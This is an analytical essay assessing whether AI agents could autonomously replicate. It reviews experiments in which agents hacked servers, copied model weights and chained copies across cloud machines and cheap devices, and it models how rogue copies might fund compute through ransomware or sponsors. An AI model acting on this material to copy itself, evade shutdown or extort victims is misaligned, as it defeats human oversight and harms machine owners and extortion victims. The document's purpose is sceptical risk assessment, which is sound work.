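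In March 2025 the group published a second study, which tested more models. Some with only 14 billion parameters could copy themselves and run the copy. Air and colleagues cite a success rate of 70 percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, again with direct access to the target. So a model does not need to be very large to copy files and start a model, provided that someone else has given it access to the target.

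### Scoring the steps one by one

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a suite that again tested the steps separately but used harder and more realistic tasks than those from 2023. The institute found that agents were better at obtaining computing power than at replicating onto it.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. The measure was pass@10, which counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and this makes the number look better than it might otherwise. For a single task, a pass@10 of 50 percent corresponds to success in only about 6.7 percent of individual attempts, since

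1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

If replication required four such tasks in a row, an agent with one try at each would complete all four about once in 50,000 attempts. With ten tries at each, it would succeed about once in 16. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the agent can try again after a failure. It can usually repeat a failed installation, but if a cloud company catches it using a false identity, it may not get another chance with that company.

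AISI, a government body which does not sell models, also reports that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. These rates measure how well agents do the component tasks, not how often they complete the whole sequence.

While scores were rising, some AI companies gave the capability less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter security, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

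### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published what they say was the first experiment to combine a break-in with full self-replication. In the basic version, a GPU server held two isolated environments, one with the agent and one with a web application that had a security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the application's machine, obtain login details, and copy a complete working system onto it, including weights, harness and inference software. The agent received no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

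They excluded runs in which the model refused. The last column of the table puts those runs back in and treats them as failures.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
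| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for the Qwen models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works". Refusals are more of an obstacle when a model is available only through an API. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but someone who kept trying would soon have got a run without a refusal, unless OpenAI closed the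 account first.

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months and is much too large to be chance, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 18 percent and 65 to 90 percent. But Claude was installing a copy of Qwen3.5-122B that the researchers had made accessible, not replicating itself. Air and colleagues present the commercial results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up, which is a fair use of them.

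Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen agent, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19 percent of its own runs. The second generation would therefore be much worse at replicating than the first, so the 81 percent is not the rate at which an outbreak would continue.

Air and colleagues also write that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33 percent, but the two had somewhat different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and it worked as a single agent, whereas the Qwen agent handed the copying to a newly started second agent. It is still striking that a 27-billion-parameter model running on one GPU could do the whole sequence.

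#### Where the runs failed

All the models in these experiments did much better at breaking into the target than at installing a working copy, although the break-in is usually the difficult part in security, and Rohlf's essay treats it that way. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs, but in well over half of those the second agent failed even to locate the model files it was supposed to copy. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control in 81 percent of its runs and produced a working copy in 13 percent. GPT-5 produced no working copies.

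The choice of targets explains much of that ordering. Each application had a single easy flaw with no further defences behind it, and the prompt specified which machine to attack. The flaws were of types common in real software, but nobody was watching these targets, so the break-in rates are poor evidence about machines that someone looks after. The installation failures are more informative, because most of these agents still had difficulty copying a large model to a new machine and getting it to run even when nothing was working against them.

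Air and colleagues answer that the trend matters more than the present limits, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Claude and GPT agents went from near zero to substantial success rates within a year, so the researchers expect open-weight models to keep improving too. This is probably right about installation, which takes the same skills on a test server as on a real one. It is less convincing about break-ins, because the rising scores come from a fixed set of easy targets and don't show how newer models would do against hard ones.

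Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems and works on their adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". That description seems accurate, but it is a weak objection because the argument for ARA doesn't require consciousness, and earlier worms lacked a planner.

#### From one copy to a chain

For a population of AI copies to keep growing, the copies must themselves be able to replicate. In one of two tests of this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and had the copy on it attack a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. The decline could mean that the later targets were harder or that the copies were slightly damaged, but Air and colleagues found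 that the copies mostly kept their abilities.

These rates apply to each step once the one before has succeeded. To get the chance that a single launch completes all three, one has to multiply them:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. In most of these runs, moreover, the researchers' own software started each new attack. When the agents had to start the next attacker themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

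For the second demonstration, the researchers rented four virtual machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

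This is a good existence proof, but one completed chain does not establish a success rate. The researchers had paid for the machines, equipped each with a data-centre GPU, and configured each so that the name of the target led to the next machine in line. The agents therefore did not have to earn money, search for victims or choose among them.

The experiment also did not measure a reproduction number, because each replica had only one target. It does allow a rough calculation. If 6 percent of attempts on new machines succeed, a replica needs about 17 attempts to replace itself before somebody removes it. At 33 percent, it needs three. A modest success rate could therefore be enough for growth if targets are plentiful and nobody is looking for replicas. Even with a high success rate, replicas could fail to spread if their first attempts get them caught.

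In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes a warning that the world is nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The experiment cannot support that warning on its own, because nobody in it was trying to remove the copies and the researchers ended the chain when they chose to.

### A worm that chose its own path

A month later, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow published a preprint that filled one of these gaps. They built a prototype worm that uses open-weight models to plan its attacks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 467* that the worm breaks into computers and runs inference on their GPUs to work out how to infect more. It does not need an account with an AI company, so no such company can cut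 off its access to a model.

Researchers released an AI-powered worm fifteen times in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and internet-connected devices. Over seven days, the worm identified an average of about 31 vulnerabilities, compromised roughly 23 machines and spread to about 20 of them, according to Particle News' *Researchers show AI powered worm that adapts and runs on infected machines*. It produced up to seven generations of copies.

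In this experiment the population did grow, and it spread through a mixed network instead of along a line of prepared targets. The difference between 23 and 20 also suggests that installation was no longer the main obstacle, although the comparison with Air and colleagues is loose because they required every copy to run a full model. The smaller connected devices in the worm's network probably did not have room for one, so some of the 20 may have been footholds that relied on a model running on another machine.

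The worm could also read newly published security advisories while running and use them to design new attacks. Unlike an ordinary worm, it could exploit additional flaws after its release, as long as some machines remained unpatched.

The worm did all this in a network of 33 machines with a known boundary. Growth in a network that small has to stop soon however capable the worm is, so the experiment gives little idea of how far it would spread on the internet. The worm also took its computing power from its victims, so the experiment is relevant to premise 4 but doesn't test whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing power.

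### Anthropic's television boxes

A worm that needs data-centre GPUs can run on relatively few machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could replicate on cheap household devices instead. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They ran several experiments, and much of the later disagreement was about whether the results together support a single conclusion.

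In one experiment, an agent had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a gaming PC, succeeded on eight of nine types, from Apple computers to a Google chip designed for AI.

In another, Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model. No single Android TV box could hold the model they used, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. But a language model works as a sequence of layers, each of which takes the numbers the previous one produced, so engineers can divide the layers among machines, which they call sharding. Zhou and Freeman put two layers on each of fifteen boxes, which cost about $55 apiece, and passed the numbers from box to box. This arrangement produced 0.39 tokens a second.

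The network experiment tested replication across eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices. Each accepted administrative connections from anyone without a password. An agent started on one machine and had to reach the others, transfer files and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed it.

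GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. So the model that could spread was too big for the devices, and the models that fitted on the devices could do most of the steps but not reliably all of them in a row. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), where they say that, for now, a model with the necessary ability needs more memory than is available. They also acknowledge that their success rate is an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory, because they left out any real break-in.

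#### What the small models could learn

The small models did improve when they could build on earlier attempts. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that each Qwen agent left notes for the next one. The success rate for getting a model running rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones.

This is the closest any of these experiments came to the adaptation in ARA's name. Only the agents' notes changed, not their weights. But notes are tiny files, and a copy that starts with a list of mistakes to avoid has an advantage over its parent. That advantage could matter a lot if the copies keep facing the same few kinds of device, but it would probably matter less if each new machine poses a new problem.

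Help from a stronger model did not have the same effect. Zhou and Freeman let a small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but it did no better because it did not know what to ask. This counts against one way around the memory ceiling, in which a weak model on a cheap device would consult a strong one elsewhere when it got stuck. GLM-5.2 could direct smaller models successfully, so pairing weak and strong models may work when the stronger one is in charge.

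#### Very slow, but not 6,300 years

Zhou and Freeman estimate that an agent running at the speed of the TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a new copy with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4. A conventional worm can infect a new machine within seconds.

Zhou and Freeman also considered a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At fifteen boxes per copy, a network that size could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4. Together, the copies would produce roughly 52,000 tokens a second, which Zhou and Freeman equate to about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive, and adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest set-up speed.

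The second of these points is misleading. The thousands of years of labour would not be the obstacle, because the copies would work at the same time. If each copy of Gemma 4 takes 71 to 150 hours to set up another, nothing fails, and nobody removes any copies, one copy would become about 133,000 after 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days. Real growth would be slower, perhaps much slower.

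The point about computing power is stronger. A criminal who wanted the output of 40 H100s could rent them instead of running two million television boxes. Zhou and Freeman say the network would instead be valuable because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expect a real replicator to use a mixture of devices, some much faster than a TV box, and not to install the model on many of them.

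### Is it propagation?

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objects to the word "self-replicating". He told Engadget that dividing a model among devices is "not full propagation". An internet worm puts a whole copy of itself on each machine, where it starts up. Each TV box held only two layers of a model and could do nothing alone. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other code, with most devices taking instructions from elsewhere in the network.

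This is a good objection to the comparison with a worm. If each box is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are available together only 46 percent of the time. A copy with no spare boxes would therefore be down more than half the time. Spares would reduce the downtime but require more boxes and more coordination.

The objection is weaker against the claim about ARA. If one group of fifteen boxes could set up another working group without human help, there would be two copies of the agent, however many devices each occupied. But no group of boxes did this, and that counts against the claim. Zhou and Freeman ran a model on the boxes in one experiment and spread a different model across imitation devices in another, but they did not combine the two.

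Bailey is also unconvinced that the post demonstrates much that is new. Mirai, a 2016 botnet whose history he helped write, already ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of chip, but a person had to prepare a version for each. An AI system might take over that work, which he says would change the economics of attack and defence without making new kinds of attack possible. He doesn't think Anthropic showed this "in a compelling way". However, Qwen's eight successes on nine types of hardware are some evidence that an AI system can do that work, since nobody prepared a version for each type. Those machines were undefended, and several were far more powerful than a camera.

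Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), he says that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis, and calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, which helps explain Martin's remark. Eight imitation devices without passwords are far from the entire internet, and the experiments did not show an agent replicating through commercial data centres either.

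Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Infobae's writer points out that it sells closed models and benefits if people see open weights as the danger, though he adds that this does not make the experiment false. Canal doubts that marketing was the motive and thinks it more likely that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness. Neither view much affects the results, which others could check by repeating the tests.

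The post is more cautious than some of the reaction to it. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", only agents that are getting better at the individual steps. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepts that the conditions were artificial but still worries that a worm that can improvise may be hard to stop if it doesn't depend on a central service. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

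### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, by the end of 2026 one with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the models that completed the network test. The index is a general score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. According to Infobae, Zhou and Freeman describe it as a rough indicator and expect an actual replicator to arrive shortly after that date.

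Other experiments give the method some support. Air and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model could replicate in a third of its runs, months after much larger models had failed completely, so size alone is clearly not the limit. But a general score may be a poor guide to this particular skill. In the Palisade results, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in 16 percent of its runs, while GPT-5.1, released in the same month, never did. If two leading models released in the same month can differ that much, a forecast based on the average of many unrelated tests could easily be off by several months in either direction.

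The forecast is also about passing a test in which the devices had no passwords. A small model that reached GLM-5.2's level could spread among such devices if it also fit on them and ran at a usable speed. Reaching that level would not by itself let it into password-protected devices. Canal told Engadget that he would have put the time for real worry somewhat later, around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic's staff may know things about current research that he doesn't. Despite his objections, Bailey also expects self-replicating models to appear, though he regards their form and consequences as completely open.

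## Whether an AI system could earn its own computing power

In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the machines. Premise 3 is that an agent could pay for its own and keep paying. Rohlf thinks either lawful online work or cybercrime could bring in enough money to keep an agent running.

His examples of lawful work include freelance writing, software development, surveys and bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their software). Most of this work pays too little for a person to live on, but he suggests that a machine might manage on pennies per transaction because it can work around the clock. He expects the income to cover some fine-tuning too, but doubts it could fund the training of new models. Cybercrime could in theory fund that training because it pays much more, but it attracts police and security researchers.

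Rohlf doesn't put a price on running an agent, and whether pennies are enough depends on that price.

### The cost of one copy

Air and colleagues give rental prices from May 2026. Their 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent ran on one A100, a data-centre GPU that cost $1 to $2 an hour. The 122-billion-parameter model needed two of the newer H100s, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour.

At $1.50 an hour, an A100 costs $36 a day, or about $13,100 a year. An agent paid one cent per transaction would need 150 transactions an hour to cover the hourly cost, and at five cents it would need 30. Payments this small might be enough, but only if the agent had a very steady supply of tasks.

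Rohlf's other example, a single bug bounty worth tens of thousands of dollars, is more plausible. A $20,000 bounty would pay for two H100s for 3.5 to 5.5 months, or one A100 for a year and a half. But companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and copies of one model will tend to find the same flaws, so a hundred copies won't collect a hundred bounties.

More capable models cost more to run. GLM-5.2, which directed the spread in Anthropic's network test, takes up more than a terabyte, and each H100 that Air and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights alone would take at least thirteen H100s, costing roughly $32 to $52 an hour at the same prices. Storing the weights at lower precision would cost less, but the models that are cheapest to run are generally the least likely to find well-paid work.

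### Break-even and growth

A copy of an AI system can pay for its own computing only if its average hourly income is greater than the hourly cost of that computing. The average must include hours spent looking for work, so a copy that needs $3 an hour and finds paid work a quarter of the time must charge $12 for each hour it works.

Now suppose that all the copies put their surplus into making more copies. If each new copy costs K to set up, and a fraction d of the copies disappears every hour, the population grows at an hourly rate of

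(r − c)/K − d.

The first term is the number of new copies that each existing copy can pay for per hour. If a hypothetical agent earns $3 an hour, pays $1.50 an hour for an A100 and spends $500 on setting up each copy, the first term is 0.003, or 0.3 percent an hour. The outcome then depends on how quickly copies disappear.

| Copies lost per hour | Average life of a copy | What happens to the population |
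|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Doubles every 9.6 days |
| 0.1% | 42 days | Doubles every 14 days |
| 0.2% | 21 days | Doubles every 29 days |
| 0.3% | 14 days | Stays level |
| 0.4% | 10 days | Halves every 29 days |

A copy with $1.50 an hour to spare takes 333 hours, or about 14 days, to save the $500 needed to start another. If copies last longer than that on average, each one more than replaces itself on average. The reproduction number in this model is (r − c)/(dK), where r is hourly income, c is hourly running costs, d is the fraction of copies lost per hour and K is the $500 start-up cost. It is 1.5 when losses run at 0.2 percent an hour.

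The set-up cost matters as much as the loss rate and is much harder to estimate. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, or a dollar or two of A100 time. The rest of the $500 would go on things their agents never had to buy, such as deposits, false identities, and accounts that a provider closed before the agent could use them. If the set-up cost were only $50, the population would double in 23 hours and could withstand losses of almost 3 percent an hour. At $1,000, it would shrink once losses passed 0.15 percent an hour. None of the replication experiments measured this cost.

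Hardware matters too. On two H100s, the same agent would lose at least $2 an hour and never make a copy.

### Competition from lawful users

The growth formula assumes that every new copy finds work at the same pay, but there is a good economic argument that competition would lower the pay. If an open-weight model can do a $3 job on hardware that rents for $1.50, anyone can rent the same hardware, run the same model and charge less. Lawful operators will keep entering the market while it is profitable, and some customers will run the model themselves, so the price of the work falls toward the cost of the computing. Many of these competitors will also have better models than the fugitive agent does, because they can buy access to commercial ones.

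Cryptocurrency mining is a simple example of the same pressure. An agent could rent a GPU and mine with it, but if mining paid more than the rent, the owner would mine with the GPU instead of renting it out.

An AI system operating in hiding also faces obstacles that a law-abiding competitor avoids. A freelance site or cloud company may ask for identity documents. A payment company may freeze an account with a week's earnings in it. Hiding takes time and money, since the system may have to move to a new server before anyone inspects the old one, or turn down a job because the client wants a video call.

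These costs need not be large to be fatal. Suppose competition has pushed the price of an hour's work down to $1.65, which is 10 percent above a computing cost of $1.50. A lawful operator makes 15 cents. A fugitive that loses a tenth of its income to frozen accounts keeps about $1.49 and runs at a loss. In general, if the market price is a fraction m above the computing cost and the fugitive loses a fraction f of its income, it can pay its bills only when

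(1 − f)(1 + m) > 1.

Competition is a weaker obstacle in the months after a model first becomes able to do some kind of job. Customers may go on paying human rates until they learn that a machine can do the work. An agent that earned $30 an hour then, with the same $500 set-up cost, could double its numbers every 12 hours until the work ran out. But lawful operators would see the same opportunity, and most of them could start with more than one machine. Competition therefore probably rules out freelance work as a lasting source of growth, but it may not prevent an early burst.

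A defender of premise 3 can reply that an agent needs to earn less than a business does, because it has to cover only its computing costs and doesn't need a profit. This holds for a single copy that nobody finds. But a population that loses copies has to replace them, so agents that earned only their computing costs would slowly die out. The population stays level only if each agent's hourly income, r, is at least c + dK, where c is the hourly computing cost, d is the fraction of copies lost each hour, and K is the cost of setting up a new copy. With losses of 0.1 percent an hour and a set-up cost of $500, this comes to $2.00 an hour, a third more than the computing costs.

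### What crime pays

Much of the competition argument doesn't apply to crime, because a ransomware victim can't choose a cheaper gang to pay. Ransomware gangs lock up a victim's data, steal it, or both, and demand money for restoring it or keeping it private. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, once calculated that profit margins could approach or exceed 90 percent. Coveware's *Law enforcement doxxing raises risk profile for threat actors* (2024) adds that organisations have become safer since then, and that every extra hour, tool or specialist a gang needs reduces its profit. An AI agent acting on its own could do some of the specialist's work, but human gangs could use agents for that work too.

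In arguing that an AI system could earn money through crime, Rohlf writes that the average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million, but most of the main published series give a far lower figure.

The figures differ partly because nobody sees every payment. Coveware's *Will Law Enforcement success against ransomware continue in 2025?* (2025) covers the cases the company handled in the last quarter of 2024. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) uses reports of suspicious transactions that banks and other financial institutions file with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Chainalysis, whose results appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, traces payments on public blockchains. Sophos, a security company, surveyed organisations for *The State of Ransomware 2024* (2024), and 1,097 of them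 disclosed what they had paid. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* logs attacks that the victims have confirmed.

| Source | Payments covered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own cases, last quarter of 2024 | $553,959 | $110,890 |
| FinCEN | Reports from US financial institutions, 2024 | about $497,000 | $155,257 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Chainalysis's blockchain tracing, 2024 | – | $12,738 |
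| Sophos | Survey of organisations that paid | – | $2 million |
| Comparitech | Confirmed attacks, 2024 | $9.5 million | – |

The FinCEN mean is the total of roughly $734 million divided by 1,476 incidents. The data include some attempted payments, so the mean is imperfect, but it is close to Coveware's. Rohlf's figure is about ten times either one and more than thirty times FinCEN's median.

Comparitech's mean is higher still, but its total for the year, $133.5 million, implies that the mean covers only about 14 payments from 1,204 confirmed attacks. The amounts that become public are probably not typical. The closest match to Rohlf's number is in Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup H1 2024*, which gives an average of just over $5.2 million, but for 56 known demands rather than payments. Rohlf names no source, so he may have had another in mind.

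Payments have risen since he wrote, though unevenly. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a mean payment of $1.88 million and a median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026. A few very large payments raised the mean, many of them from law firms targeted by a group called Silent Ransom. Its members phoned employees posing as IT support, and in some cases walked into the offices and talked staff into letting them use a computer. An AI agent might manage the phone calls. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that in the third quarter the mean fell to just over $1 million and the median rose to $400,000.

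Rohlf's main point about crime largely holds with the corrected number. The median payment in FinCEN's data, $155,257, would rent an A100 at $1.50 an hour for nearly 12 years. The correction matters more for his suggestion that ransoms could pay for training new models, because training models costs far more than running them.

Most victims don't pay, however. Help Net Security reports that fewer than one in four of the incidents Coveware sees now end in a payment. Coveware put the rate at 15 percent in the second quarter for attacks that only stole data. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a higher rate, 48 percent, among surveyed organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted. If the chance of payment is one in four, an agent has about a 24 percent chance of getting nothing from five successful attacks in a row. A single copy with only enough money to rent computing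 power for two weeks might be shut down before a sixth attack, while a group of copies that shares its money could keep running.

### Police and the growth rate

Rohlf thinks the threat of arrest will not deter AI agents: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." He concludes that governments rely too heavily on deterrence to reduce cybercrime.

He is right about prison, but police also seize servers and money, and they arrest people who provide services to criminals. In October 2024, for instance, they arrested an administrator of a "bulletproof" hosting service, meaning one that tolerates criminal customers. Such actions raise the loss rate d and the set-up cost K, whether or not the target can feel fear.

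Some evidence suggests that disrupting ransomware gangs reduces their income. FinCEN reports that total payments fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, after authorities disrupted the ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit gangs, although the number of incidents fell by only 2 percent. Other factors may have contributed to the fall in payments. New gangs also replace old ones quickly. Help Net Security reports that 42 groups claimed their first known victims in the third quarter of 2026. An agent that copied itself widely might be similarly hard to shut down, but gangs can recruit from a large supply of people, while the agent would have to pay to run each new copy.

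### How many copies crime could support

The growth formula doesn't account for the market's limited size. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It expects that total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, much as its 2024 total rose from $813 million to $892 million.

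Renting an A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $13,140 a year. If AI agents collected all $820 million and spent it on A100s, they could rent about 62,000 of them for a year, or 68,000 if the total reaches $900 million. The $820 million would support between 12,000 and 19,000 copies if each ran on a pair of H100s.

These figures are upper limits, which the agents could reach only by driving every human gang out of business. A 1 percent share of the market would support about 620 copies on A100s. Losing copies also lowers the limit, because growth stops when income per copy falls to c + dK rather than c. With losses of 0.2 percent an hour and a $500 set-up cost, each copy has to bring in $2.50 an hour, and the whole market would support about 37,000 copies.

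More attacks would not necessarily bring in more money. In 2025, attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50 percent while total payments fell by 8 percent, so income per claimed attack dropped by nearly 40 percent. A wave of extortion by AI agents would probably lower it further, since victims who expect to be attacked again have more reason to keep backups and less to trust an attacker's promise.

Other kinds of crime would raise the upper limit on what an AI could earn. Rohlf mentions estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, reports that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025 and that about 59 percent of it, or $2 billion, went to North Korea. The full $3.4 billion would rent roughly 259,000 A100s for a year. But a newcomer can't easily enter a market in which one state's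 hackers take more than half the money.

A population of 62,000 copies is far smaller than the millions that Kinniment and colleagues worried about, and its hardware is modest next to that of a leading AI company, but it is very large for a criminal organisation. Running all week, the copies would work as many hours as about 260,000 people in full-time jobs. There could also be more agents than chips, because inference software can serve several agents from one GPU. Even the 620 copies from a 1 percent share would be a serious nuisance if they were spread over many providers. The size of the market therefore prevents unlimited growth paid for by ransomware, but still allows a population big enough to matter.

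### From an attack to an income

All of these calculations assume that the agent can collect the money. An attack that the cloud security company Sysdig documented in July 2026 and named JadePuffer suggests that this step can fail even when the technical work succeeds. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* describes how an AI agent entered a server through a known flaw, moved to a second server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When an attempt to create an administrator account failed, the agent found and fixed the problem within 31 seconds, which is the sort of adaptation that the 2023 definition of ARA requires.

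But the agent never saved the encryption key, so nobody could have restored the data after a payment. The Bitcoin address in the note was also a common placeholder in software documentation. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* calls the address functional. The two descriptions could both be right, since an example address can be valid and belong to someone else. In that case, the payment would have gone to a stranger.

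This business did poorly, but its problems may not be hard to fix. Saving a key and using the right address are much easier than breaking into a server, and a person or a better harness could handle the key and the address. One such failure is weak evidence that agents will keep failing to get paid.

JadePuffer is even weaker evidence that an agent could support itself, because it had human help. Michael Clark, Sysdig's senior director of threat research, said that a human had set up the operation, pointed it at the target and provided the infrastructure. According to Financial Express, the agent also used database credentials from an earlier compromise by someone else. Because the agent did not have to pay for its servers, even a successful ransom would not have shown whether it could budget for its own, transfer the money to a provider that would accept it, and do so again the next month.

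In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude ran an automated store in the company's office as a small business for about a month. Running a shop requires decisions about money over weeks, so it is closer to earning a living than finishing a single task is. However, Anthropic provided the premises, and the shop had a lawful company behind it. Even a healthy profit in a lawful trial like this would not show that an agent could find customers and open accounts with nobody vouching for it.

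### Sponsors

An agent may not need to earn anything if a person is willing to pay for its computing power. Many individuals could afford an A100 at about $13,100 a year, and a sponsor might want a share of the proceeds, believe that AI systems should be free, or just be curious. In the growth formula, a gift counts the same as a wage. The competition argument also doesn't apply to gifts, since a sponsor is not comparing the agent's prices with anyone else's.

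Whether a sponsored agent counts as rogue depends on how much control the sponsor has over it. Someone who rents the server in his own name can switch it off, so his agent would not be rogue in METR's sense. A donor who sends cryptocurrency to an agent's wallet and has no access to its machines can only stop donating.

Sponsorship doesn't grow as fast as a population of copies can, though. A sponsor who can afford one A100 may not be able to afford a hundred, which would cost $1.3 million a year. Sponsors could plausibly support the first few copies, but a much larger population would have to earn money from customers, take it from victims, or use machines without paying for them.

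## Whether an AI system could spread by breaking into machines

An agent that can't pay for computers might take over other people's (premise 4). Rohlf treats computer worms as a precedent. People have been releasing worms since the 1980s, and some spread extremely fast, but none kept growing indefinitely. The reasons they stopped are a guide to what an AI system would face, though some apply to it less than others.

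### Five worms and their limits

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. It got into Unix computers through flaws in common network programs and by guessing passwords, and it could run on only two kinds of machine. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris had it install itself one time in seven regardless, in case administrators set their computers to falsely report one. Copies built up and slowed the computers so much that people noticed. The usual estimate of its reach, 6,000 computers or about a tenth of the internet, began as a guess.

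The Slammer worm (2003) exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. The worm was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted in a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached about 90 percent of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines.

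The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research group GovAI, estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm elsewhere too. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done damage on the order of $100 billion.

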